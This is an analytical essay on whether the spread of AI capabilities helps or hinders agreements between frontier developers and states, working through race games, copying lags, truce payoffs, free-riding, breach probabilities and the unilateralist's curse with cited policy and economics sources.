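# Whether the Spread of AI Capabilities Makes Cooperation Between Developers Easier or Harder

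## What spreads, and what cooperation would require

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies and state programmes able to build AI systems at or near the most capable level of the day. A new capability seldom stays with one developer for good, because rivals read that developer's papers, hire its staff, train their own models on the outputs of its models, steal its files or arrive at the same idea independently. This spread from those who first have a capability to others is called capability diffusion.

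Writers on AI policy have mostly treated the diffusion of AI capabilities as a danger. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives the usual reasons: advanced capabilities may reach incautious people who could cause a pandemic or a major cyberattack, and foreign adversaries may narrow a country's lead. Diffusion also changes relations between developers. A developer that fears being overtaken may race, meaning it moves faster or takes less care than it would if a binding rule held its rivals to the same pace. An agreement among developers or their governments could remove the reason to race. Does diffusion make such an agreement easier or harder to reach and keep?

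In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if developers shared their code and ideas freely, one developer would be less likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. He also argued that the leader could no longer pause without being overtaken, and that a larger pool of competitors would find it harder to coordinate. Some writers now conclude that diffusion weakens the reason to race, because nobody can expect to get far enough ahead to dominate. Others reply that it adds parties who can break an agreement and makes their compliance harder to check. A third view is that only a developer with a clear lead can risk restraint, and that diffusion removes that lead.

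### Gap, copying lag and entry

These writers partly mean different things by "diffusion". It can mean a narrowing of the gap, which is the leader's advantage over a given rival in time or in measured capability. It can mean a shortening of the copying lag, which is the time between one developer reaching a capability and its rivals having it too. It can also mean entry, which is a rise in the number of independent developers at or near the frontier.

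Suppose developer A gains 5 points a month on some test of capability, while developer B discovers nothing itself and copies each of A's advances after six months. B then trails by 5 × 6 = 30 points. Each later row of the table changes only one of the three quantities.

| Case | A's pace (points a month) | Copying lag (months) | Gap (points) | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 6 | 30 | 2 |
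| The gap narrows | 3 | 6 | 18 | 2 |
| The copying lag shortens | 10 | 3 | 30 | 2 |
| A new developer enters | 5 | 6 | 30 | 3 |

The gap narrows because A has slowed down. The copying lag halves, but the gap stays the same because A has doubled its pace at the same time. The new developer copies A on the same terms as B. If B also did its own research, the gap and the copying lag would differ more. A and B could be equally capable overall, while each still needed six months to reproduce any particular discovery by the other. This matters for agreements because a developer that secretly broke one would have six months before the other could reproduce what it had discovered.

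*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. An image classifier of a given accuracy cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The access effect is that more people can afford what used to be the best performance, and the performance effect is that those who spend the most get better results for the same money. In the paper's example, a large investor reaches a capability first, followed by a mid-sized company and then an individual, by which time the large investor has moved well ahead. If a thousand laboratories became able to train last year's best model, misuse might therefore rise considerably without the number of frontier developers increasing. In a field where useful performance has a ceiling, however, the leader stops gaining and the others catch up.

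A leader also cannot tell from its lead in months how long it could safely stop. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, splits a follower's progress into its own research and what it copies from the leader. When the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it slows as it catches up. In Gan's main scenario, a follower six months behind takes twelve months to catch a halted leader, and copying initially accounts for 81% of its progress. Gan derived the 81% from an assumed lead and an assumed catch-up time, not from measurement, so it illustrates the mechanism and does not estimate how much any real developer depends on copying.

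The argument that diffusion weakens the race depends mainly on a short copying lag, because arriving first gives a developer little advantage if rivals soon have the same capabilities. The worry about too many parties depends on new developers entering, and the case for a clear leader depends on the size of the leader's advantage over its rivals. Evidence for one of these changes is therefore weak evidence about the others. For example, if the same two companies began to copy each other in three months instead of twelve, an agreement between them would still have two parties.

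### How capabilities travel

Capabilities move between developers by several routes.

- Publication: researchers present methods at conferences and release code, though Pilz and colleagues observed in 2023 that frontier developers had become reluctant to share even basic details of their models.
- Open weights: a developer publishes a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify it, which Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, treat as partial open-sourcing.
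- Distillation: a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, for which it needs the stronger model's answers but not its parameters.
- Movement of staff: researchers take what they know to a new employer.
- Chip access: a developer that already knows the methods buys or rents the hardware to use them, or pools chips in many places, as *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes.
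- Theft: spies or hackers take parameters or research secrets, and Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, recall that even the wartime atomic bomb project leaked to the Soviet Union.
- Independent discovery: a rival finds the same method by itself.

How capabilities spread affects which kind of diffusion results. Open weights give a finished model to everyone at once, but a recipient with few chips still cannot train the next one. Theft by a single state may let it catch up with the developer it stole from, while leaving every other developer where it was. Bostrom expected that if publication gave everybody the same algorithms, the main remaining differences would be computing power and data. Access to chips would then decide who could enter the field.

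### What the parties would agree to

Cooperation can take the form of common safety rules, limits on speed, or mutual inspection. Common rules leave competition largely intact. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) counts a company as cooperating if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety, security and social benefit, and stresses that the company can still compete in research. Limits on speed are more demanding. They require pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability progress so that safety work can keep up, and a company that paces alone may fall behind its competitors.

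Both kinds of promise raise the question of how parties can verify that the others are keeping an agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models pacing between firms that see each other's internal progress only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before anyone responds, which makes breaking the agreement more attractive. Mutual inspection is meant to shorten that delay. Gan describes a demanding version that the forecasting group AI Futures Project proposed for the United States and China. Each side would declare its computing hardware, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and large training runs would take place only in audited clusters.

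Firms and states face different obstacles to cooperation. A government can write a safety rule into law and fine firms that break it, but no authority can enforce such a rule on the United States and China. Firms, however, must comply with competition law, which forbids collusion at the expense of consumers, and an agreement to slow AI development could look like collusion.

### Two games

Whether an agreement can hold depends on what each side gains by breaking it. The literature on AI races uses two standard game theory models of this.

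The prisoner's dilemma dates from 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher persuaded a couple of colleagues to play such a game a hundred times, and Albert Tucker supplied the story about prison sentences to explain it to psychologists. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses these payoffs to show how advocates of racing see AI development, a view the paper goes on to reject. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, and only the ranking of the payoffs matters here.

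| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing in either case. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, when they could have had 3 if both had held back. Each side's willingness to sign is the step from 2 to 3, which is how much better it expects to do under a kept agreement than in an open race. Its temptation to cheat is the step from 3 to 4, which is what it gains by secretly breaking an agreement that the other keeps.

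An agreement needs some form of enforcement to remove the temptation to cheat, such as a fine, retaliation in a later round, or inspection with consequences. In Gan's analysis, a cheater whom the monitors catch in time gets only the payoff of an open race. With the payoffs in the table above, a cheater with a 50% chance of being caught in time can expect (4 + 2) ÷ 2 = 3, the same as for complying. The agreement therefore holds if the monitors catch at least half of all cheaters in time.

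The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can settle for a hare alone, but a hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases a hare gets nothing. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence has this structure, which they call a trust dilemma, because the race itself risks war and loss of control over the AI. Their payoffs are as follows.

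| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A now gets 10 by doing the same and 2 by racing, so the temptation to cheat is negative. If B races, A still does better by racing, getting 1 instead of 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable. An agreement can hold without enforcement, because a side that trusts the other to comply gains nothing by breaking it.

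Askell and colleagues give a general test of how much trust cooperation requires. A party should cooperate if, given the probability *p* that the other side cooperates, its expected payoff is higher from cooperating than from defecting. For the stag hunt above, the condition is 10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which holds when *p* is above one ninth. *The Stag Hunt*, an introductory post on the forum LessWrong, uses the same payoffs except that a stag is worth 4, so *p* must be above one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, the condition is 3*p* > 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* > 2. No probability satisfies this, so a party should defect even if it is certain the other side will cooperate.

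Cooperation also depends on how much a state loses if it trusts a rival that cheats. Suppose a state that holds back alone expects to be subjugated, so its payoff is −7 instead of 0. The game is still a stag hunt, but the state now needs to be more than 50% confident that its rival will hold back too. Inspection then reassures both states, even though neither would want to cheat if it were sure the other would hold back.

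Which game fits AI depends partly on how dangerous the parties believe AI is. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the same forum, sets the value of nobody building superintelligence at zero. Let *W* be the gain from winning, *D* the size of the loss in a catastrophe, and *q* the chance that whoever builds it causes one. Building while the other side pauses is then worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. This turns negative once *q* exceeds *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*), and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. That threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 50% if the two are equal in size. The argument's weak point is its assumption that both sides use the same numbers. A government that puts the risk at 1% would still be tempted to cheat a rival that puts it at 20%, so an agreement between them would need enforcement against the government that sees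 less risk.

Racing between developers does not prove that their incentives favour it. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, points out that people can race even when the incentives do not favour it, like cities each hurrying to drag a wooden horse through the gates before their enemies do. Askell and colleagues note that when the same parties meet repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can make a prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt. This works only if the loser of one round can still retaliate in the next.

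### What the winner would get

A decisive lead, meaning an advantage large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, would take that ability away. The usual term in the literature is "decisive strategic advantage", from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote his definition, which requires "complete world domination", so a company with the best product and most of the customers would fall far short of it.

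Stakes are winner-take-all when whoever finishes first gets nearly everything and the others get little or nothing. A decisive lead would create such stakes, but they can exist without one. Pilz and colleagues mention algorithmic trading, where a slight advantage in speed can bring outsized profits, and companies that build AI into products their customers already use, which may keep those customers even after rival models catch up. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, using one number for the capability gap between them and a separate number, from 0 to 1, for the winner's advantage, where 1 means winner-takes-all. Askell and colleagues doubt that AI development must have a finish line, since it may be a perpetual race to stay ahead.

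When competitors can copy a capability sooner, a decisive lead is harder to gain, because the leading developer has less time to turn its technical advantage into dominance. Faster copying may do little to reduce winner-take-all stakes like those in trading, where a lead of a few days can be enough to capture most of the gains. In those cases, having competitors closer together could give every developer more reason to hurry.

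## The case that diffusion weakens the race

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model about as good as the reasoning model OpenAI had released four months earlier. Many people in the United States took this as a reason to race harder. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that if China had caught up, both countries should race less, because a truce makes more sense the closer the race is. They doubted that China had really caught up, since OpenAI had already announced a stronger model.

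### Why a tie might favour a truce

Goldstein and Salib compare the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner receives $50 million and the loser dies. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the rival has all ten miles to go, should run, because the rival has almost no chance. If both runners begin at the starting line and can agree to call the race off, so that nobody gets the money and nobody dies, they should plainly do so, because each would otherwise face an even chance of death.

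As the gap closes, each country has to take the possibility of losing more seriously, so the former leader can expect less from racing. The result also becomes harder to predict. A country that dislikes gambling with its own survival will accept a smaller but safer gain, and this dislike matters most when the odds are even.

Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that AI development, unlike a footrace, may have no finish line and may reward a large lead much more than a small one. They suppose that a country whose AI is 5% better than its rival's captures an extra 5% of world output, while one whose AI is 10% better captures an extra 20%. Such contests have "momentum": each further step ahead is worth more than the last, so the leader has good reason to press on. When two countries are tied, however, the first step ahead is worth the least, so a little extra investment gains almost nothing, and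 the rival can cancel that gain by investing the same amount.

The flat stretch discourages cheating on a truce only when the cheating would gain a small lead. By Goldstein and Salib's figures, the first five points of lead are worth 5% of world output and the next five are worth 15%, so a country that expected a secret project to put it ten points ahead in one go would weigh the full 20%. In the footrace, which has a finish line and a fixed prize, extra speed matters most when the runners are level, and Goldstein and Salib accept that tied runners should run as fast as they can if they cannot call the race off. So if some threshold in AI development brings dominance to whoever crosses it first, extra effort helps most when the two sides are tied, and avoiding a race depends on whether they can make a truce that they trust.

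### Why copied software might give no lasting lead

A short copying lag also supports the view by making first place less valuable. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, start from the fact that a model is computer code, which one country can share without losing it. If the leader immediately shared every new model, nobody could gain a decisive military advantage from having the best one. They also think sharing would sacrifice less than disarmament. Giving up missiles frees money for things like hospitals, but giving up advanced AI would also mean losing the medicine and economic growth that the same systems would have brought.

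A promise to share would not be credible on its own, because either country could secretly build a better model and share a worse one. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose that the two governments merge a leading laboratory from each country and fund it so generously that it stays ahead of all others. Each country would then know that it had the best model in the world. The governments would also have to split the computing power for running models roughly equally, because a country with 10,000 times less computing power could run only one copy of the shared model for every 10,000 its rival ran.

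Unplanned copying may already be having a similar effect. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who spent 35 years building American businesses in China, disputes the belief that whoever first builds human-level AI will gain a permanent advantage. That belief, according to Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, rests on three assumptions:

- AI development has a finish line. Graylin replies that competitors can and will replicate any advance, and that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years.
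- The United States can preserve its lead by denying China chips. By Graylin's estimate the lead shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its chip controls.
- The winner takes nearly everything. Graylin answers that models are becoming commodities. The Chinese models that appeared around the Lunar New Year of 2026 came within a few per cent of the best American ones at about a tenth of the price, and the most popular model in the coding tool Cursor changed almost every month in 2025.

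Alvin Wang Graylin, interviewed on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, put American spending on AI at over $1 trillion a year and Chinese spending at $50–80 billion, for models that score within 2% or 3% of each other. He said the extra spending gets the United States a week or two at the top of the rankings. If first place brings nothing more than that, a country loses little by promising not to race for it.

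The legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, go further and argue that a leader who speeds up also speeds up its rivals. Their main example is OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek matched. Researchers had long suspected that a model would improve if it used more computation to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release of o1 proved that the idea worked, and competitors shifted their effort toward it. This effect makes racing self-defeating only if rivals catch up more quickly as the leader speeds up. If they always needed six months to match each advance, a faster leader would still pull further ahead.

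Nearly all the evidence in these arguments concerns models that developers had released. By selling a reasoning model, OpenAI showed competitors that such models worked. Anthropic was selling access to its models, so DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax could train on more than 16 million exchanges with them in the distillation campaigns that Arbel and Tokson describe. A country that secretly broke a truce would keep its model inside its own data centres. Its rival would have to rely on spies, defectors or its own discoveries, and might not know there was anything to look for. A short lag in copying released models is therefore weak evidence of how long a secret lead would last. Arbel and Tokson expect espionage to be effective, since AI companies guard their models less well than governments guard nuclear secrets, but this is a narrower claim than saying that AI knowledge leaks by every route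 at once.

Some technologies have not leaked. The makers of stealth aircraft and of the machines that print the most advanced chips have kept their lead for decades, because these products depend on factories and on skills that nobody can learn from a paper. A lead in AI could also last if systems became able to improve themselves quickly. Arbel and Tokson treat this as the best case for a durable lead, but they expect diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity as the eventual bottlenecks. Graylin has a similar doubt, because a system still needs data, tools and slow physical experiments to discover anything new, however intelligent it is. Neither argument settles the empirical question of whether these limits would take effect soon enough to prevent a decisive lead.

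Even a temporary lead could be dangerous. Arbel and Tokson observe that a country could turn one into a lasting victory only by using it to conquer or permanently disable its rival, and Graylin expects that the rival's response to any such attack would devastate both sides. But a country that knows it will lose its lead in three months has a reason to use it now, and a rival that sees this has a reason to strike first. Goldstein and Salib fear this sequence, which is why they want both countries to receive the most powerful systems at the same time. Shortening the lag from a year to three months makes a lead less useful but also adds pressure to act on it quickly, and the danger disappears only when the lead is too short to win a war.

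### Repeated rounds and the stag hunt

Graylin also thinks Washington is using the wrong game to model its rivalry with China. The prisoner's dilemma in its simplest form has one round and no communication, whereas the United States and China can observe and respond to each other's conduct for years. He recommends tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then doing whatever the other side did last. Diffusion matters to this strategy because a country can retaliate only if its rival has not gained a decisive lead. Repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain, since two countries that each expect the other to cheat can keep cheating indefinitely.

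He considers the stag hunt the better model. Fortune (2026) published a similar reading of the competition between the United States and China, in which part of the stag is preventing mistakes, such as an escalation spiral that begins when each side overestimates the threat from the other. In Graylin's version, the United States is hunting the stag of superintelligence alone, while China collects hares by putting ordinary AI into factories and schools.

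In a stag hunt, no hunter can catch the stag alone, but people who believe in a decisive lead think one country could build superintelligence alone and dominate the world with it, so they would deny that the race is a stag hunt. The comparison therefore illustrates Graylin's conclusion about decisive leads without giving a separate reason to accept it. Graylin also qualifies the comparison. He suggests that the stag hunt fits commercial competition and that a repeated prisoner's dilemma fits national security, where most of the fear of a decisive lead lies.

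### A shared fear of misuse

Diffusion may also give rivals a common enemy. Terrorists and criminals fear retaliation less than governments do, so Graylin regards their use of advanced models as a bigger and more certain threat than an attack by a rival state. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model attracted attention for finding flaws in software. Graylin points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, soon proved about as capable. Rival governments both lose if such abilities reach people who would attack banks or hospitals, whichever country is ahead.

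This fear has at least led governments to talk. During the Beijing summit of May 2026, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries would discuss how to keep advanced models away from "nonstate actors", according to Semafor. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). The next summit, in September, ended without a formal AI agreement, though American officials had announced plans for a line for the two sides to report incidents (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

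Bessent said that Beijing was willing to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead, Lawder reported for Reuters. As an official defending his government's policy, he had an obvious reason to say so, but the talks are still at best ambiguous evidence that parity brings rivals together.

Fear of misuse also gives governments a reason to keep models from third parties, but not necessarily a reason to slow down. Two governments could cooperate closely against hackers and still race each other, just as the nuclear powers agreed to stop the spread of the bomb while building more of their own. The copying that erodes a lead also puts capable models in the hands of criminals. Graylin wants American laboratories to release open models comparable to China's, which would reduce the advantage of being first but increase the shared danger. An agreement against misuse would probably restrict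 the diffusion that he thinks makes the race pointless.

### What a two-state model finds as the gap closes

In the two-state model of Roussel and colleagues, each state chooses whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Racing raises a state's chance of winning, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which ruins both. A state that pauses and wins does so safely. A safe win has a value of 1 and ruin has a value of −*C*, so *C* = 2 means that ruin is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

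Four situations, called worlds, can result. When *C* is high enough, both states pause ("Safe Harmony"). When it is low, both race ("Preemption"). For some values in between, the game is a stag hunt ("Trust"). When one state is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other races to overtake it ("Subversion").

The authors write that Preemption dominates near parity, where the temptation to cut corners is at its peak. That would be bad news for Goldstein and Salib. The formulas in the paper's appendix are kinder to them. A state will keep to a mutual pause if

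*C* ≥ [*W* ÷ (1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *q* − 1.

Here *W* is the winner's advantage, *s* is the chance that a racing winner keeps control (85%), *B* measures how much racing helps against a pausing rival, and *q* is the rival's chance of winning if both behave alike. In the "Informed Enemies" case, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and *B* is 1.5, so the condition becomes *C* ≥ 5.18*q* − 1. This gives the following thresholds.

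| Leader's chance of winning | Leader keeps the pause if *C* is at least | Laggard keeps the pause if *C* is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 3.7 |
| 70% | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.6 |

A mutual pause needs both states, so it holds only if *C* reaches the laggard's threshold, which falls from 3.7 to 1.6 as the gap closes. A laggard with a 10% chance of winning raises it to 33% by racing against a paused leader. Because the laggard causes ruin only if it wins, racing adds about 5 percentage points to the risk of ruin. A tied state that races raises its chance from 50% to 82% and adds about 12 points. The tied state gains more from racing, but it is also much more likely to cause ruin, so a smaller *C* is enough to deter it.

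Parity makes a pause possible at a lower cost of ruin, but the two states still have to trust each other. At a tie, a state that expects its rival to race will race too unless *C* is above about 8.9. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. Reducing the winner's advantage helps more directly. Lowering *W* from 1 to 0.7 reduces the threshold for keeping a pause at a tie from 1.6 to 0.8.

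The leader in the top row keeps to the pause at any cost of ruin, even zero, which seems to contradict the footrace, but the two agreements differ. A mutual pause in this model makes both states careful and leaves the leader with its 90% chance of winning. Goldstein and Salib consider a truce that cancels the contest and preserves the balance of power, so a leader who signs it gives up a likely victory. A clear leader could reasonably accept the pause and refuse the truce.

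### A truce in numbers

A made-up example shows how the gap affects a truce of the second kind. Suppose each country values winning at +100, losing at −100, and a kept truce at +20. A country with a 90% chance of winning expects 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 from an open race, so it refuses the truce. If its chance is 50%, it expects 0 and signs. A country does better under the truce whenever its chance of winning is below 60%.

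Now suppose a country that cheats in secret doubles its odds of winning. For a tied country, odds of 1 to 1 become 2 to 1, so its chance of winning rises to two thirds and its expected payoff to about 33. In each cell below, the leader's payoff comes before the follower's.

| Leader's chance in an open race | Open race | Truce, both comply | What each would get by cheating alone |
|---|---|---|---|
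| 90% | 80, −80 | 20, 20 | 89, −64 |
| 60% | 20, −20 | 20, 20 | 50, 14 |
| 50% | 0, 0 | 20, 20 | 33, 33 |

Closing the gap makes the leader willing to sign an agreement but also gives the follower a reason to break it. The leader's willingness to sign rises from 20 − 80 = −60 to 20 − 0 = +20 as the gap closes, while the follower would sign in every row. A follower far behind has no temptation to cheat, because it would probably lose even with double the chance of winning. At a tie, it gains 13 by cheating. The leader's temptation to cheat falls as its advantage shrinks, but it still gains 13 by cheating at a tie.

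Inspection could close the difference. If cheaters caught in time get only 0, the payoff of an open race, inspectors need to catch 40% of them, since 0.6 × 33 is about 20. But close rivals also have less time to respond. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has halted, but only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. Deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan finds that an agreement between two equally capable countries holds only if a cheater would need a lead of at least 6.9 months for that lead to be decisive.

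Even an exact tie between firms does not guarantee restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that two tied firms cannot sustain pacing if the danger from AI is low, because each prefers an open race to an agreement that both keep. When the danger is moderate, both prefer pacing, but they can sustain it only if each sees the other's internal progress within a certain time. When the danger is high enough, they can sustain pacing however late they see each other's progress. Goldstein and Salib explain well why tied rivals would want a truce, but they admit that each would worry about the other racing in secret, and a tie does not remove that worry.

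### Why smaller stakes help more than a smaller gap

Suppose instead that copying makes first place less valuable, so that winning is worth +50 and losing −50, while the truce is still worth 20. A tied country can expect about 17 from cheating and 20 from complying, so the truce holds without inspectors. With smaller stakes, some leading countries that would otherwise refuse will also sign, because a country needs a better than 70% chance of winning to prefer the race, up from 60%. At +20 and −20, even a country with a 90% chance of winning would sign and comply, because it could expect only 16 from an open race and about 18 from cheating. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also finds, in a calibrated model of three AI companies, that the contest for the prize accounts for most of the racing.

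A shared fear of misuse could have the same effect if racing made misuse more likely. If any race, open or secret, reduced each country's payoff by an extra 15, cheating at the original stakes would be worth 33 − 15 = 18, again less than the truce. If criminals would get the models anyway because a third country was publishing them, the payoff from the truce would also fall by 15, and cheating would be as tempting as before.

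This assumes that the truce keeps its value when the prize shrinks. If both halved, the truce would be worth 10, cheating would still be worth 17, and the temptation to cheat would return. Goldstein and Salib have reason to expect the truce to hold its value better than the prize, because economic growth, scientific progress and cures for disease do not require one country to dominate the other. The argument that diffusion weakens the race is therefore strongest where copying removes the chance of domination and leaves those benefits intact. It is much weaker where copying only brings two rivals level and one of them could still win outright.

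## The case that more developers make agreements harder to keep

Copying may make first place less valuable to two rival countries, but it may also bring other developers to the frontier. If ten developers sign an agreement, any one of them can break it, and each may hope to benefit from the other nine's restraint without holding back itself. Economists and political scientists have argued for decades about how the number of participants affects cooperation, mostly in cartels, alliances and arms control.

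### Free-riding

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Someone who provides a benefit that a whole group enjoys bears the full burden of providing it but receives only a share of the benefit. In a larger group that share is usually smaller, so members have more reason to free-ride, that is, to enjoy the benefit while others provide it.

Suppose a developer gives up 4 units of value by holding back, and this produces 10 units of benefit that all the developers share equally. With two developers, each receives 5 units from its own restraint, so it holds back even without an agreement. With ten, each receives only 1, so it does better by 3 if it leaves restraint to the others. Yet if all ten held back, each would gain 10 − 4 = 6.

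The sociologist Pamela Oliver objects that the empirical findings conflict with Olson's theory. She thinks the findings make sense because a larger group has more resources and more people who might contribute. Her point applies well to work that developers can pool, since ten companies can pay for more safety research than three. It applies less well to restraint, because nine careful companies cannot make up for a tenth that releases something dangerous.

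### Bargaining, detection and punishment

Free-riding is one difficulty. The political scientist Kenneth Oye argued in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985) that a larger number of states also makes it harder to reach an agreement, notice who has broken it and punish them.

Three parties have three relationships to manage, while ten have 45. Oye compares the Cuban missile crisis, in which two governments had to find a way to avoid war, with the crisis of 1914, when it was far harder even to work out which states mattered and what each wanted. A party also gains bargaining power if the others cannot do without it. Olson observed that a cartel usually needs every firm in its industry, because a single outsider can keep expanding its sales at the cartel's high price until the members have lost everything they gained. A firm that knows this can demand most of the profit in return for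 joining. The last frontier developer to sign a pacing agreement could make a similar demand, perhaps for a larger quota of computing power.

A larger group is also more likely to include an unreliable member, such as a state that cares little about the future, is too weak at home to carry out a policy of retaliation, or cannot tell whether others are cheating. Inspectors also have more sites to cover.

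Cheating also becomes harder to punish when there are more developers. Tit-for-tat, which Graylin recommends to the United States and China, works well between two parties because retaliation falls only on the one that cheated. Oye imagines twenty prisoners instead of two, where any one of them can get all the others convicted by confessing. If the rest retaliate by confessing next time, they also harm the prisoners who kept silent, and cooperation may collapse. Similarly, if one of ten developers cheated and the other nine could respond only by racing, they would also punish each other and increase the danger that had led them to sign.

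Developers would need a way to punish only the one that cheats, such as cutting off its supply of chips. Oye thinks states can build institutions to do this, with agreed definitions of cheating and collective enforcement. During the Cold War, for example, Japan and the NATO countries kept a common list of goods that none of them should sell to the Soviet Union, so nobody had to retaliate over a sale the list allowed. But he warns that creating and running such an institution can itself require extraordinary cooperation.

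### How the risk of a breach grows

Suppose each of *n* parties has a probability *e* of breaking an agreement in a given year, independently of the others. The probability that all of them keep it is (1 − *e*)^*n*, so the probability that at least one breaks it is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*. The middle column below gives the probability of a break when *e* is 5%. The last column gives the value of *e* at which the agreement would be as safe as one between three parties with *e* at 5%.

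| Parties | Chance of at least one breach, if *e* is 5% | *e* needed to match three parties |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 14% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 23% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 40% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.8% |

Increasing the number of parties from three to ten cuts the average time before the first breach from seven years to two and a half. If diffusion adds those seven parties, the agreement will be weaker unless diffusion also makes each party about 70% less likely to cheat.

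A reduction of that size is possible. In the numerical example of a truce between tied countries, halving the stakes turned a gain of 13 from cheating into a loss of 3, so a party that cheated only for gain would stop. But parties also break agreements for reasons that have little to do with the stakes, such as a change of leadership or a misreading of what the others are doing. If those reasons account for two of the five percentage points in each party's chance of a breach, ten parties would still have an 18% chance of at least one breach even if none of them gained from cheating.

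Newcomers may also be less reliable than the developers already at the frontier, and their reliability may matter more than their number. Adding one party with a 50% chance of cheating to the original three raises the risk from 14% to 57%, a larger increase than seven ordinary newcomers would cause.

Developers that follow the same news may not act independently, although the formula assumes they do. Suppose that in nine years out of ten nobody cheats, but in the tenth a crisis between the United States and China gives every party a 50% chance of cheating. Each party's overall chance is still 5%, but the chance of at least one breach is now 9% for three parties and 10% for ten, so adding seven parties barely raises the risk. Fewer years have a breach than if the parties acted independently, but in a crisis about half the parties break the agreement at once. If parties are instead most tempted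 to cheat when everyone else is complying, breaches seldom coincide, and the chance of at least one can be as high as 15% for three parties and 50% for ten.

Agreements among more developers also require more trust, even when nobody is tempted to cheat. In Katzke and Futerman's stag hunt, a side should hold back if it thinks the other is more than one-ninth likely to do the same. With more developers, if cooperation fails when any one of them defects, the chance that *all* the others hold back must exceed one-ninth. If the others decide independently, each must be at least 33% likely to hold back when there are two of them, and at least 78% likely when there are nine.

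### The unilateralist's curse

Parties with good intentions can cause the same trouble. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone but judge separately whether some step is worth taking. Any of them can take it alone, so it happens even if only the most optimistic member approves. A larger group is more likely to include someone who badly overestimates the benefits. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

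Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all four kept the secret. The staff of the *Progressive* magazine then worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy was shielding nuclear policy from public scrutiny. Similarly, if one developer publishes the parameters of a powerful model, its rivals achieve little by withholding theirs, even if they all do.

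In the mathematical version, each judge sees the true value of the step plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each judge has a 16% chance of wrongly approving the step. The formula for breaches then gives about a 50% chance that at least one of four judges approves it, and about an 82% chance with ten judges.

Better evidence can reduce the risk almost as much as having fewer judges. If the errors were half as large, each judge would be wrong only 2.3% of the time, and the chance that at least one of ten approved would fall from 82% to 21%, close to the 16% risk from a single judge with the poorer evidence. The number of judges also matters less when a step is obviously terrible. If its true value is −3, the chance that any of ten judges approves it is only 1.3%, even with the larger errors. The curse is therefore most serious where informed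 people disagree about whether something is dangerous, as they do about advanced AI.

A similar problem arises when any one party can block something useful. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a treaty that takes effect only if every signatory ratifies it. If each signatory independently has a 90% chance of ratifying, the treaty has a 73% chance of taking effect with three signatories and a 35% chance with ten.

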